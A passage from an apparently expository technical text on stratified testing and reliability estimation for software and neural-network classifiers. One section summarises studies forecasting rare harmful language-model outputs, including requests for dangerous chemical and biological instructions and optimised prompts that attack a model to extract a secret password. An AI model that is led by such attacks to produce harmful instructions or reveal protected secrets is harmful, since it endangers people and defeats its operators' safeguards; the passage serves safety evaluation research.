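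Chen and colleagues describe a simple way to limit the damage. The tester runs one test in every stratum, then repeatedly adds a test wherever n_h/W_h is lowest. For ten tests at the post office, this gives 6 clear, 2 faint, 1 smudged and 1 postmarked picture. With the original failure rates, these tests find a failure 35% of the time, compared with 12% for ten random tests. If all the failures are among the clear pictures, they find one 10.4% of the time instead of 12%. The large gain in the first case seems worth the small loss in the second. If there are more strata than tests, the tester has to merge some strata first.

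### When the failure rates are uncertain

The comparisons so far treat the failure rates as fixed numbers. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, objects that testers don't know the rates in advance, and that treating them as known systematically favours random testing. He instead models the rates as random variables, which describe what a tester might reasonably expect before testing.

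The simplest case has k strata with one test in each. Suppose the k failure rates are independent and have the same expected value μ. The stratified tests then all pass with probability (1 − μ)^k. The probability that k random tests all pass is the average of (1 − p)^k over the possible values of the overall failure rate p. This average is at least (1 − μ)^k, because p also has expected value μ and (1 − x)^k is a convex function of x on [0, 1]. So the stratified tests are at least as likely as the random tests to find a failure, even though the allocation ignores the sizes of the strata.

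Random tests mostly land in the largest strata, so their success depends heavily on whether those strata contain failures. Testing each of the k strata once reduces this dependence, and Gutjahr finds that it can make detection up to k times as likely. The ratio approaches k when one stratum contains nearly all the inputs and every stratum has the same small chance q of failing on all its inputs. The stratified tests then find a failure with probability close to kq, compared with close to q for random tests.

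The effect is smaller with the post office's weights. If there is a 1% chance, independently for each stratum, that the network fails on every picture in it, four stratified tests find a failure 3.9% of the time and four random tests find one 1.9% of the time.

A tester can't rule out the case in which stratified testing found a failure only 1.8% of the time, but should weigh it against the equally possible cases in which the failures are in smaller strata. This argument depends on expecting the same failure rate in every stratum. It is stronger if the tester expects rare inputs to fail more often, which is plausible for a network that saw few of them in training. If the tester expects common inputs to fail more often, random testing may be the better choice.

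*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) also defends partition testing, arguing that some earlier conclusions that it is inefficient were wrong. Chen and colleagues accept that Gutjahr's result supports partition testing, but caution that different assumptions about the failure rates can lead to quite different conclusions. Their own guarantee covers the worst case, so it does not need such assumptions, but the possible gain is smaller.

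### Objections to proportional allocation

According to Chen and colleagues, Simeon Ntafos, co-author of the 1984 study, argued in 1998 that proportional allocation makes partition testing, the stronger method, behave like random testing, which already gives proportional numbers on average. His simulations showed little difference between the two. Raising the number of tests from 100 to 4,000 increased detection under proportional allocation only from 93% to 99.95%, which he considered a poor gain for the extra tests.

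Chen and colleagues replied that probabilities already close to 1 leave little room for improvement, and that the last few percentage points may be worth the extra effort in a safety-critical system. They recommended proportional allocation for testers who know nothing about where the failures are, and denied having called it the best method.

The post office example supports both sides. With 100 tests and the original failure rates, equal allocation is almost certain to find a failure, while proportional allocation is only three percentage points more likely to find one than random testing. If the failures are among the clear pictures, equal allocation finds one only 37% of the time. The choice between equal and proportional allocation depends on how much the tester trusts the strata. Ntafos (2001), in *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing*, noted that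 recent studies had concentrated on proportional allocation.

Boland, Singh and Cukic (2002), in *Stochastic orders in partition and random testing of software*, question the measure itself, because testers usually want to find as many faults as possible, not just one. They derive conditions under which partition testing tends to find more faults than random testing. Proportional allocation does not increase the average number of failing tests, so a tester who wants more of them has to test the strata with the highest failure rates more heavily.

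### The cost of sorting inputs

Böhme and Paul (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, compare the methods by time instead of by number of tests. They assume ideal conditions for partition testing, in which every stratum is perfectly homogeneous and the tester samples each one exactly once in random order. A random test takes one unit of time, and a stratified test takes c units because it includes analysing the program.

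Progress here means the share of the input domain that belongs to strata with at least one test. This share grows steadily under stratified testing. Under random testing it grows faster at first, then slows as more tests land in strata that already have one. With 100 equal strata, and stratified tests that each take twice as long as a random test (c = 2), random testing has reached 55% of the domain after 80 units of time and stratified testing 40%. Stratified testing catches up after 160 units, when both have reached 80%.

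Böhme and Paul prove that reaching a share x takes longer on average with stratified testing if c exceeds about

1/(ex − ex²),

where e is about 2.718. For x = 0.9 the limit is 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a stratified one must take less than 41. The formula is an upper limit for strata of any sizes. For many equal strata, the two methods already break even at about c = 2.6.

For networks, c is often close to 1, because judging the output takes much longer than sorting the inputs. Suppose a person needs five seconds to label a digit and a computer needs 10 milliseconds to sort a scan. Finding one postmarked picture then takes about 50 scans, or half a second, which makes c about 1.1. Sorting time is therefore a weak objection to stratified testing here, although this doesn't prove that stratified testing is faster, since real strata are not homogeneous. The objection is stronger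 if people have to record the attributes of every input by hand, or if an automatic oracle judges outputs in milliseconds.

### What carries over to neural networks

The detection formulas apply to any system that passes or fails on each input, including a neural network. But the studies of ordinary programs can't establish whether networks have strata with unusually high failure rates, which has to be tested on networks.

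Chen and colleagues describe three patterns that failures can form in a program's input domain: a solid block, a narrow strip and scattered points. A wrong condition in the code typically produces a strip. Methods that spread tests evenly work well when failures form blocks or strips. One such method, adaptive random testing, generates several random candidates for each test and runs the one farthest from the tests already run. In 9 of 12 programs, it found the first failure with considerably fewer tests than random testing, up to 50% fewer. In the other three programs, the failures were scattered points and the improvement was not statistically significant.

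A network's failures may lie in small pockets throughout the input domain, as in Gilmer and colleagues' experiment with two spheres. If the pockets take up a similar share of every stratum, the failure rates are nearly equal and stratifying gains almost nothing. The highest failure rate compatible with Gilmer and colleagues' random tests is about 1.5 in ten million. Even at that rate, a million equal strata with one test each would find an error at most 15% of the time, because the probability of detection under proportional allocation can't exceed np, the number of tests times the failure rate. Gilmer and colleagues found errors by searching for them rather than sampling at random.

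A partition can still be useful when failures lie in scattered pockets, because the detection formula depends on each stratum's failure rate, not on the shape of the failing region inside it. Failing inputs with very different pixel values may all involve a postmark or low confidence. In Morikawa and colleagues' collection of online comments, for example, five random tests from the least confident fifth would find a failure 85% of the time, compared with 10% for five from the most confident fifth.

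However, the low-confidence failures may be less informative, because engineers already expect errors when a network is unsure. A confident error can reveal a fault that nobody suspected, and most errors in Li and colleagues' networks with exchanged labels were confident. A tester who wants to find different kinds of failure should therefore keep some tests in the confident strata, even though those tests are less likely to fail.

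Recent experiments on networks give only indirect evidence about partitioning. Ren and colleagues found a small gain from coverage guidance, but coverage guidance also changes how the tests are generated, so the gain can't be credited to stratifying. A direct test would draw three samples from the same pool of inputs, one at random, one with equal numbers from each stratum and one in proportion to stratum size, and compare how many distinct faults each finds.

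*PSALM* (2025) extends proportional sampling to metamorphic testing, which checks whether a system's outputs for related inputs are consistent. For example, moving a scan one pixel to the right should not change the digit that the post office's classifier reports. A tester can check this without knowing the correct digit, which is useful for networks whose outputs take a lot of work to label. Each test is a group of related inputs, so the tester has to decide how to sample groups as well as single inputs. The *PSALM* experiments used eight programs with 184 deliberately faulty versions.

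## What to do with empty and sparse strata

When a partition has many strata, some are usually empty, with no tests or no logged inputs, and others are sparse, with too few tests for a useful estimate of the failure rate. The weighted estimate requires a failure rate for every stratum, so the tester has to fill the gaps.

### Three reasons for an empty stratum

| Why the stratum is empty | Weight | Failure rate | Treatment |
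|---|---|---|---|
| No real input can fall in it | Zero | Irrelevant | Remove it |
| Real inputs could fall in it, but the log has none | Unknown, probably small | Unknown | Estimate the total weight of all such strata |
| The log has inputs from it, but nobody has tested any | Known | Unknown | Test some of them |

At the post office, a picture by definition cannot be both blank and postmarked, so removing the stratum for such pictures changes nothing. Letters addressed in gold ink are possible, but a September log may contain none. Postmarked pictures are in the log with a weight of 0.02, so if none of them has been tested, the tester can label a few. Requiring a minimum number of tests per stratum prevents strata that appear in the log from going untested.

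The tester needs a reason to call a stratum impossible, such as a contradiction in its definition. Absence from the log is not enough, because possible inputs, such as those with gold ink, can also be absent from it.

Dropping an untested stratum amounts to guessing its failure rate. If the tester drops the postmarked stratum and rescales the other weights to sum to 1, the estimate is the same as if postmarked pictures failed as often as the rest of the mail. Without rescaling, the estimate is the same as if they never failed. The table shows the result of each treatment, assuming the tester knows the other three failure rates exactly.

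| Treatment of the untested postmarked stratum | Failure rate it assumes there | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out, keep the other weights | 0% | 0.67% |
| Leave it out, rescale the other weights | 0.68% | 0.68% |
| Merge it with smudged pictures | 5% | 0.77% |
| Count it as always failing | 100% | 2.67% |
| True value | 30% | 1.27% |

### Filling in an untested stratum

**Merging** combines the empty stratum with a neighbour and applies the neighbour's results to both. It requires no further tests, but it assumes that the network fails equally often in both strata. Some methods for image classifiers make a similar assumption when they label an empty cell by majority vote.

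The timing of the decision to merge also affects the estimate. If the tester runs 100 random tests and merges the two strata only when the sample contains no postmarked picture, the estimate averages about 5% below the true failure rate over many repetitions. If the tester merges the strata before sampling, postmarked pictures enter the merged stratum at their natural rate and the estimate stays unbiased. However, merging smudged and postmarked pictures raises the estimate's variance by about 9% under proportional allocation.

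**Worst-case filling** counts every input in an untested stratum as a failure. The overall failure rate then satisfies

p ≤ Σ W_h p_h (over tested strata) + Σ W_h (over untested strata).

This needs no assumption about the untested strata, but each one adds its whole weight to the upper limit. One untested stratum with a weight of 0.02 adds only 0.02. With 10,000 equally common strata and 1,000 tests in different strata, the untested weight is 0.90, so the limit is at least 0.90 even if every test passes. If the 1,000 tests are a simple random sample, the tester can avoid this by ignoring the strata when calculating the limit, because the untested regions had a chance of being drawn in proportion to their weight.

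**Borrowing strength** uses the other strata to judge what failure rates are plausible. In a beta-binomial model, each p_h is a random draw from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and the number of failures in n_h tests is binomial. The tester chooses a and b to fit the results across all strata. If stratum h had f_h failures, its estimated failure rate is

(a + f_h) / (a + b + n_h).

This estimate lies between the stratum's own result, f_h/n_h, and the average over strata, a/(a + b). Suppose the post office divides its mail into 40 strata, and the results fit a = 1 and b = 19.

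| Results in the stratum | Raw failure rate | Estimate from the model |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | none | 5.0% |
| 2 tests, no failures | 0% | 4.5% |
| 2 tests, 1 failure | 50% | 9.1% |
| 20 tests, 6 failures | 30% | 17.5% |
| 200 tests, 60 failures | 30% | 27.7% |

The model prevents two lucky or unlucky tests from deciding a stratum's estimated failure rate, but it also pulls the estimate for a truly bad stratum towards the average. For an empty stratum, its range of likely failure rates can be too narrow. With these parameters, the model gives only a 1 in 900 chance that an untested stratum fails more than 30% of the time, which is the failure rate of postmarked pictures. This calculation assumes that the empty stratum is like the others, but a stratum may be empty because its inputs are unusual.

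### Estimating the weight nobody has seen

For strata missing from the log, even the worst case is unavailable at first, because nobody knows their weights. Their total weight is called the missing mass, which *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces to work by Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The Good–Turing estimator of it is

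(number of strata with exactly one logged input) / M,

where M is the number of logged inputs. If 37 strata each hold exactly one of 10,000 scans, the unseen strata together have a weight of about 0.0037. Under worst-case filling, they add 0.37 percentage points to the upper limit.

To see why this works, consider a stratum of weight W_h. It is missing from the log with probability (1 − W_h)^M, so the expected missing mass is

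Σ W_h(1 − W_h)^M.

The same stratum appears exactly once with probability M·W_h(1 − W_h)^(M−1). Dividing the expected number of such strata by M gives

Σ W_h(1 − W_h)^(M−1).

The two sums differ only by one factor of (1 − W_h) in each term, so the estimator is too high on average, by less than 1/M. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimator's worst-case expected squared error is between 0.6080/M and 0.6179/M. For 10,000 scans, the typical error is therefore at most 0.8 percentage points. With only 37 single-scan strata, it is probably nearer 0.1 percentage points.

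The log has to be a random sample of current use, and the strata must come from a rule fixed beforehand. Clusters computed from a log are never empty in that log, so a tester who uses them as strata would have to sort a second log into them.

#### Counting kinds of failure

*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a version of the estimator that counts only items of interest. Suppose 10,000 random tests reveal 12 kinds of failure, four of which occur only once. The kinds not yet seen then have a total probability of about 4/10,000. If the tests find no failures, the estimate is zero, which is not a useful limit.

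*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) handles that case by counting every kind of behaviour a program shows, whether or not it is a failure. It compares software testing to ecological surveys, which use the rare species found to help estimate how many species remain unseen. If the monitoring registers any failure as a new kind of behaviour, the chance of a first failure on the next test is no higher than the chance of a new kind of behaviour. Böhme tested the estimators on six open-source programs, running an automated testing tool for a total of 8.2 months, and found reasonably low bias.

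This argument does not carry over directly to strata, because a failing picture can easily be in a stratum that already contains thousands of passing ones. A low missing mass therefore limits only the failures in unseen strata.

### Estimating the variance from single tests

A stratum with one test has a failure estimate but no usable variance estimate. Survey statisticians face this problem regularly. *Bayesian Estimation of Variance under Fine Stratification via Mean-Variance Smoothing* (Mosaferi and Sugasawa, 2026) lists several large surveys that draw one unit per stratum at the first stage, including the US Current Population Survey.

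The usual remedy is to collapse the strata into pairs. The estimate of p still uses every stratum separately, and the pairs serve only to estimate its variance. If strata g and h form a pair and I_g and I_h are their results (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass), the pair contributes

(W_g I_g − W_h I_h)²

to the estimated variance. For n equally common strata, a pair contributes 1/n² if its two results differ and nothing if they agree. If 12 of the 500 pairs in a partition with 1,000 strata disagree, the standard error is √12/1,000, or 0.35 percentage points.

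On average, each pair contributes the correct variance plus (W_g p_g − W_h p_h)², so the method overestimates the variance unless paired strata have similar weights and failure rates. Mosaferi and Sugasawa therefore advise pairing strata by something known in advance, such as size or location. They warn that pairing them by their test results can make the estimate too low. For example, a tester who pairs failures with failures and passes with passes would estimate the variance as zero.

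*CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* recommends the t-distribution when there are few strata, with half as many degrees of freedom as strata. Its formula for a pair of strata divides the squared difference by four, which gives the variance of the pair's average. The variance within each stratum is the squared difference divided by two.

Mosaferi and Sugasawa propose an alternative that doesn't pair strata. It fits smooth curves to the means and variances of strata arranged in order. The method performed well in their simulations, but it assumes normally distributed results, so it is poorly suited to pass/fail data.

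If every test passes, all pairs agree and the collapsed estimate is zero.

### When every test passes

No failures in n tests does not mean a failure rate of zero. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate u at which the chance of n random passes, (1 − u)^n, falls to 5%:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. At 99% confidence the limit is about 4.6/n. Medical researchers use the 3/n limit, called the "rule of three", for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and adds that researchers should ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. For a network, the equivalent question is how well the oracle detects failures.

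| Passing tests in a stratum | 95% upper limit on its failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 700 | 0.43% |

The rule also gives an upper bound on the weight of a stratum that is missing from a log. If none of 10,000 random letters used gold ink, the weight of that stratum is below about 3/10,000. This bound holds for one stratum chosen in advance. A thousand missing strata could have a much larger total weight, which is why the Good–Turing estimator is needed.

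#### One passing test in each of many equal strata

Suppose inputs fall equally often into each of n strata, and we run one random test in each (proportional allocation). If the overall failure rate is p, the chance that all n tests pass is at most (1 − p)^n, which is the chance for n tests drawn at random from the whole input space. The upper limit on p after n passing random tests therefore also holds here. If all the tests pass with 100 strata, p is below about 3% with 95% confidence.

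The same run provides very little information about any one stratum. A stratum that fails 95% of the time still passes a single test 5% of the time, so one passing test shows only, with 95% confidence, that the stratum's failure rate is at most 95%. A stratum could fail that often without raising the overall failure rate above 1%. To show that each stratum fails less than 3% of the time, an engineer needs about 100 passing tests in every stratum, or 10,000 in total.

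#### Unequal weights

With unequal weights, one test per stratum no longer gives the random-testing limit. Suppose the post office runs one test in each of its four strata, and all four pass. Write q_h = 1 − p_h for the pass rate in stratum h. The upper limit on p comes from the lowest overall pass rate, Σ W_h q_h, for which four passes still have a 5% chance:

q₁ · q₂ · q₃ · q₄ = 0.05, with no q_h above 1.

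For a fixed product, the sum Σ W_h q_h is smallest when all the terms W_h q_h are equal. The tester can find the solution as follows:

1. Making all four terms equal would require a pass rate of 2.9 for postmarked pictures. That is impossible, so set it to 1.
2. Making the other three terms equal would require a pass rate of 1.03 for smudged pictures, so set that to 1 as well.
3. For clear and faint pictures, solve 0.70·q₁ = 0.20·q₂ and q₁·q₂ = 0.05. This gives q₁ = 0.120 and q₂ = 0.418.

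The lowest overall pass rate is 0.70 × 0.120 + 0.20 × 0.418 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.267, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.733. Four random tests that all pass give an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 0.527. The stratified limit is worse because only one test covers the clear pictures, which make up 70% of the mail, while four random tests would include 2.8 clear pictures on average.

For larger samples, the stratified limit is approximately

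3 × (the largest value of W_h/n_h).

This follows because −log(1 − p_h) is close to p_h when p_h is small, so the chance that every test passes is 5% when Σ n_h p_h ≈ 3. Given that sum, the overall failure rate is highest when all the failures are in the stratum with the most weight per test. If an improved classifier passes all 1,000 tests, the upper limit is 0.30% under proportional allocation, the same as for random testing. It is 0.65% under the Neyman allocation calculated for the old classifier, and 0.83% with 250 tests in each stratum. Giving extra tests to the postmarked pictures made the estimate more precise when the classifier often failed on them, but it raises the upper limit when every test passes.

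*On some reliability estimation problems in random and partition testing* (Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos, 1993) also compared the two methods by their upper confidence limits and took the cost of each error into account.

Adding a few tests to an empty stratum can lower the limit considerably. In the next table, 980 tests are divided among the other three kinds of picture in proportion to their weights, and all of them have passed.

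| Postmarked pictures tested, all passing | 95% upper limit on the overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30% |
| 1 | 1.90% |
| 5 | 0.90% |
| 20 | 0.30% |

Without postmarked tests, no number of tests elsewhere can bring the limit below 2%.

The tester should calculate the overall limit directly instead of adding up separate limits. For four separate limits to all hold with 95% confidence, each must hold with 98.75% confidence. For the 1,000 proportional passes, the weighted sum of these limits is about 1.7%, nearly six times the correct limit.

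### Failures too rare to appear in tests

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) consider a chat model that is likely to give a forbidden answer to one prompt in a hundred million. A test set of a million random prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in use would contain about a hundred. Passing all million tests would only limit the failure rate to 3 in a million, which would allow 30,000 failures in ten billion prompts.

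None of the remedies above can narrow that gap. Merging and the beta-binomial model can only combine passes from different strata, and the collapsed variance is zero. Worst-case filling and the Good–Turing estimator deal with empty strata, but the dangerous prompt may belong to a common one. Hamlet and Taylor suggest building a stratum for a feared catastrophe, for example from a fault tree, which shows the combinations of faults that could cause it. This is worthwhile but helps only with failures that somebody can imagine.

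#### Extrapolating from near misses

A pass/fail result does not show how close an input came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that information to forecast failures that did not occur in testing. Each query to a language model has an "elicitation probability", the chance that a randomly generated answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The forecast works as follows:

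1. Measure the elicitation probability of each of m evaluation queries.
2. Convert each probability P to a score, ψ = −log(−log P), which rises with P.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate for each one the fraction S of queries that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n. The score there, −(log n + b)/a, is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

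The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the highest values follow a Gumbel tail, in which log S falls in a straight line.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the forecast probability is about 0.002 for the worst of 10,000 queries, 0.017 for 100,000 and 0.065 for a million.

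Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, because this takes far less computing than sampling many answers. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

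| Forecast of the worst query | Straight line through the top ten | Normal curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in factors of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 factors of ten means that the forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about 50. The method did better with more queries, and 86% of its forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, it correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

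These forecasts are useful as early warnings of failure, but they are much weaker than a confidence limit. Ten scores determine the line, so a different evaluation set can change it noticeably. Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation set, and they drew both sets of queries from the same distribution.

#### Later tests of the forecast

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the probability of any harmful answer, not just a fixed one, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the model directly would need. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and multiplied each result by the original model's probability of that answer divided by the altered model's. This is importance sampling,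 and the ratios keep the estimate unbiased for the same reason that stratum weights do.

They also found that small changes of wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. In one case, rewording a question without changing its meaning raised that probability from about 1 in 10 million to 28%. A stratum of questions with the same meaning can therefore be far from homogeneous.

Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded questions to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. This was an easy test of extrapolation because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and both contained rewordings of nearly the same 309 questions.

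Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts that users had written to chatbots and that were labeled as toxic in a public collection. The score was based on the probability that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of 2,050 other prompts.

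Whether a forecast is too high or too low can depend on the size of the evaluation set. In a separate analysis of one small model on a broader set of flagged prompts, the average forecast was too low when made from 1,000 prompts, nearly right from 5,000 and too high from 25,000.

Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast can be far too low when a rare kind of input occurs in use but is missing from the evaluation set, which leaves its stratum empty. In their example, a model must keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are specially optimised attacks. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contains none of these attacks, so the line describes only the ordinary prompts, but a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one.

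Training the model to make its highest scores follow the line, rather than changing the forecast, reduced the squared error about 60-fold in the password example. A gentler form of training reduced it about threefold on the toxic prompts. But the training needs many scored prompts of the kinds expected in use, and it was tested only on kinds the model had trained on.

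## A worked method for image classifiers

Most of the strata so far have been large, so a person has had to label every test. Researchers at the University of Liverpool and elsewhere instead propose cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct label. One labelled picture then serves as the oracle for its whole cell, and a computer can run thousands of tests there without further labelling.

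They first described the method in a workshop paper, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), and then in a longer paper, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021). The 2022 paper by Dong and colleagues, which supplied the example of points in the unit square, is a revision of the longer paper.

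### How small a cell has to be

The method relies on a property called **r-separation** in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020). A set of inputs is r-separated if any two inputs with different correct labels are at least 2r apart. For pictures, the distance is the largest difference in any single pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A ball of radius ε around a picture contains every picture that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel. If ε is smaller than r, any two pictures in the ball are less than 2r apart, so they have the same correct label.

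Yang and colleagues measured the smallest distance between training images of different classes in each of four datasets. They compared these distances with the size of the changes researchers usually make to try to fool a network.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Usual size of change |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.212 | 0.031 |
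| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Zhao and colleagues set r to half of each of the first two distances, which gives 0.369 for MNIST and 0.106 for CIFAR-10. They use balls of radius 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10.

These distances describe only the pictures in the datasets. To get the figure for SVHN, Yang and colleagues had to remove three of 73,257 pictures, including a duplicate with two different labels. Other kinds of data can be less clearly separated. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) reports that eight of 13 datasets were fully separated, while the other five contained very similar inputs with different labels.

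Adding data can also shrink the smallest distance but never increase it. Zhao and colleagues measured an r of 0.0044 on a sparse artificial dataset and 0.0020 on a dense one. If two classes touch, the true r is zero, and the measured value depends mainly on how many points the tester has collected.

### The two-dimensional example

For the unit-square classifier, the measured r is 0.004013, so Zhao and colleagues make each cell 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

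The weights come from **kernel density estimation**. This places a small smooth hill on each of the n data points and adds the hills together. In two dimensions, the estimated density at a point x is

(1/(nh²)) Σ K((x − X_j)/h),

where X_j is the j-th data point, K is the shape of the hill (here a normal distribution) and h is its width, called the bandwidth. The paper prints the one-dimensional form, with nh in place of nh². A cell's weight is the density at its centre times its area, 0.000016, so a density of 1.5 gives a weight of 0.000024. To measure the uncertainty of the weights, the tester redraws the dataset many times with replacement and refits the density each time.

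Cross-validation, which tests the fit on held-out data, gave a bandwidth of 0.2. Kernels this wide extend past the edges of the square, so the tester has to rescale the weights to sum to 1. If the points were evenly spread, about 29% of the density would fall outside the square.

The next step is to find each cell's correct label, which depends on the data points it contains.

| Type of cell | Data points inside | Correct label | Failure rate |
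|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | At least one, all with the same label | That label | Measured |
| Empty | None | The network's most common answer in the cell | Measured |
| Boundary | Some with different labels | Not needed | Set to 1 |

The computer measures a cell's failure rate by drawing random points uniformly from the cell and counting how often the network's answer differs from the cell's label. Setting the failure rate of boundary cells to 1 applies the worst-case assumption described for untested strata.

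The overall estimate is the usual weighted sum, Σ Ŵ_i p̂_i, where Ŵ_i and p̂_i are the estimated weight and failure rate of cell i. Since both are uncertain, the variance has three terms per cell:

Σ [p̂_i² Var(Ŵ_i) + Ŵ_i² Var(p̂_i) + Var(Ŵ_i) Var(p̂_i)].

#### The assumptions

Zhao and colleagues state six assumptions for this version of the method, and some are much safer than others.

| Assumption | How far to trust it |
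|---|---|
| A minimum distance between classes exists, and the data reveal it | Doubtful where classes touch |
| The data follow the operational profile | Often false, because developers balance their training sets |
| All inputs in a cell have the same correct label | Only as good as the measured r |
| The network does better than random guessing in every cell | The most doubtful, because it decides the label of every empty cell |
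| Inputs are evenly spread within a cell | Reasonable for cells 0.004 wide, doubtful for pictures |
| All weights and failure rates are independent | False for the weights |

The weights cannot be independent because a bandwidth of 0.2 spans 50 cells. Neighbouring cells get their weights from nearly the same data points, so their errors rise and fall together. If the errors of 50 equally important cells were perfectly correlated, their combined standard error would be about seven times what the formula gives. Zhao and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify and assume it mainly to keep the mathematics manageable.

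#### The printed upper bounds

For the unit square, the paper reports an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899. These numbers do not fit the stated formula, which adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate. The square root of 0.000004 is 0.002, so the bound should be about 0.0088. The printed bound matches 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.000004, which uses the variance without taking its square root. The other two artificial datasets show the same pattern, allowing for rounding.

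The bounds are correct if the column actually contains standard deviations, but far too tight if it contains variances. The papers don't state which it contains, but the variance formula suggests standard deviations. With a bandwidth of 0.2, the density can't exceed about 4, so no cell's weight is much above 0.000064. Even if every weight were uncertain by 100% and each cell had only two tests, each of the formula's three terms would total at most 0.000064 × 0.0049 across all cells. The total variance would then be below about 0.000001, a quarter of the printed value.

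On that reading the arithmetic is right, but the margin of 0.000008 is still much too small to believe because it leaves out the shared errors in the weights and any mistake in the labels of empty cells.

### Why the estimates miss the test error

The test error is the share of a separate set of labelled inputs that the network gets wrong. If those inputs follow the operational profile, the test error is an ordinary random-sampling estimate of p. The first three rows of the table cover the artificial datasets, and the estimates for images come from the workshop paper.

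| Dataset | Test error | Estimate from the method |
|---|---|---|
| Unit square, main example | 0.0180 | 0.0049 |
| Unit square, sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0083 |
| Unit square, dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0052 |
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0853 | 0.234 |

If the test error is a fair guide, the estimate is too low for the points and too high for the pictures, for different reasons.

#### Points: the network marks its own work

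For the main example, Zhao and colleagues take the low failure rate as a sign that the network is robust, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its answer. But a network can give the same wrong answer throughout a cell.

The method can miss this kind of error in empty cells. A cell 0.004 wide usually lies entirely on one side of the network's decision boundary, so the network gives the same answer everywhere in it. The method takes the answer that wins the vote as correct, so it records a failure rate of zero for the cell even if that answer is wrong. With two classes, the recorded failure rate of an empty cell can't exceed one half. If the network is wrong on 90% of the cell, the method records 10%.

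There may be many such cells, since a dataset of 10,000 points can occupy at most 10,000 of the 62,500 cells, leaving at least 84% empty. The results fit this explanation, because the test error is almost ten times the estimate for the sparse dataset, 3.7 times for the main example and only 1.5 times for the dense one. Chance is a less likely explanation, because even if the main example had only 1,000 test points, its test error would be about three standard errors above 0.0049.

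The assumption that justifies the vote is also too weak when there are more than two classes. A digit classifier that is right on 30% of a cell does better than random guessing, which would be right on 10%. But if it gives the same wrong digit on another 40%, that digit wins the vote.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong if the network performs very badly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label inputs there. A cheaper check is to compare the votes with labelled test points that were not used to set up the cells. If the vote is right for all 300 points in a random sample from empty cells, then with 95% confidence it is wrong for less than about 1% of such points.

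#### Pictures: the tests contain noise

Drawing evenly from a ball of radius 0.3 around a digit means adding a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3 to every pixel independently. Networks trained on clean pictures make more mistakes on these noisy ones, so the estimate is higher than the test error.

In adversarial training, the network learns from pictures altered to fool it, which usually makes it less sensitive to small changes. In the revised paper, Dong and colleagues report that this training raised the test error on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs from 0.0854 to 0.1628 but cut the estimated failure rate from 0.3152 to 0.0968. The estimate therefore went from well above the test error to well below it.

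Which network is more reliable depends on whether real inputs contain such noise. Post office scans contain smudges, faint ink and crooked digits, but hardly ever independent noise of up to 30% in every pixel. The estimate for pictures therefore reflects both accuracy and tolerance of noise that may not occur in use.

### Two compromises for pictures

A grid on the pixels would have far too many cells, even if each were 0.6 wide, the width of the MNIST balls. Both versions of the method avoid this by using an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a picture into a few numbers and the other rebuilds the picture from them. The tester estimates the density of the operational profile in the "latent space" of compressed pictures, which has 8 dimensions for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10.

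#### The heaviest cells

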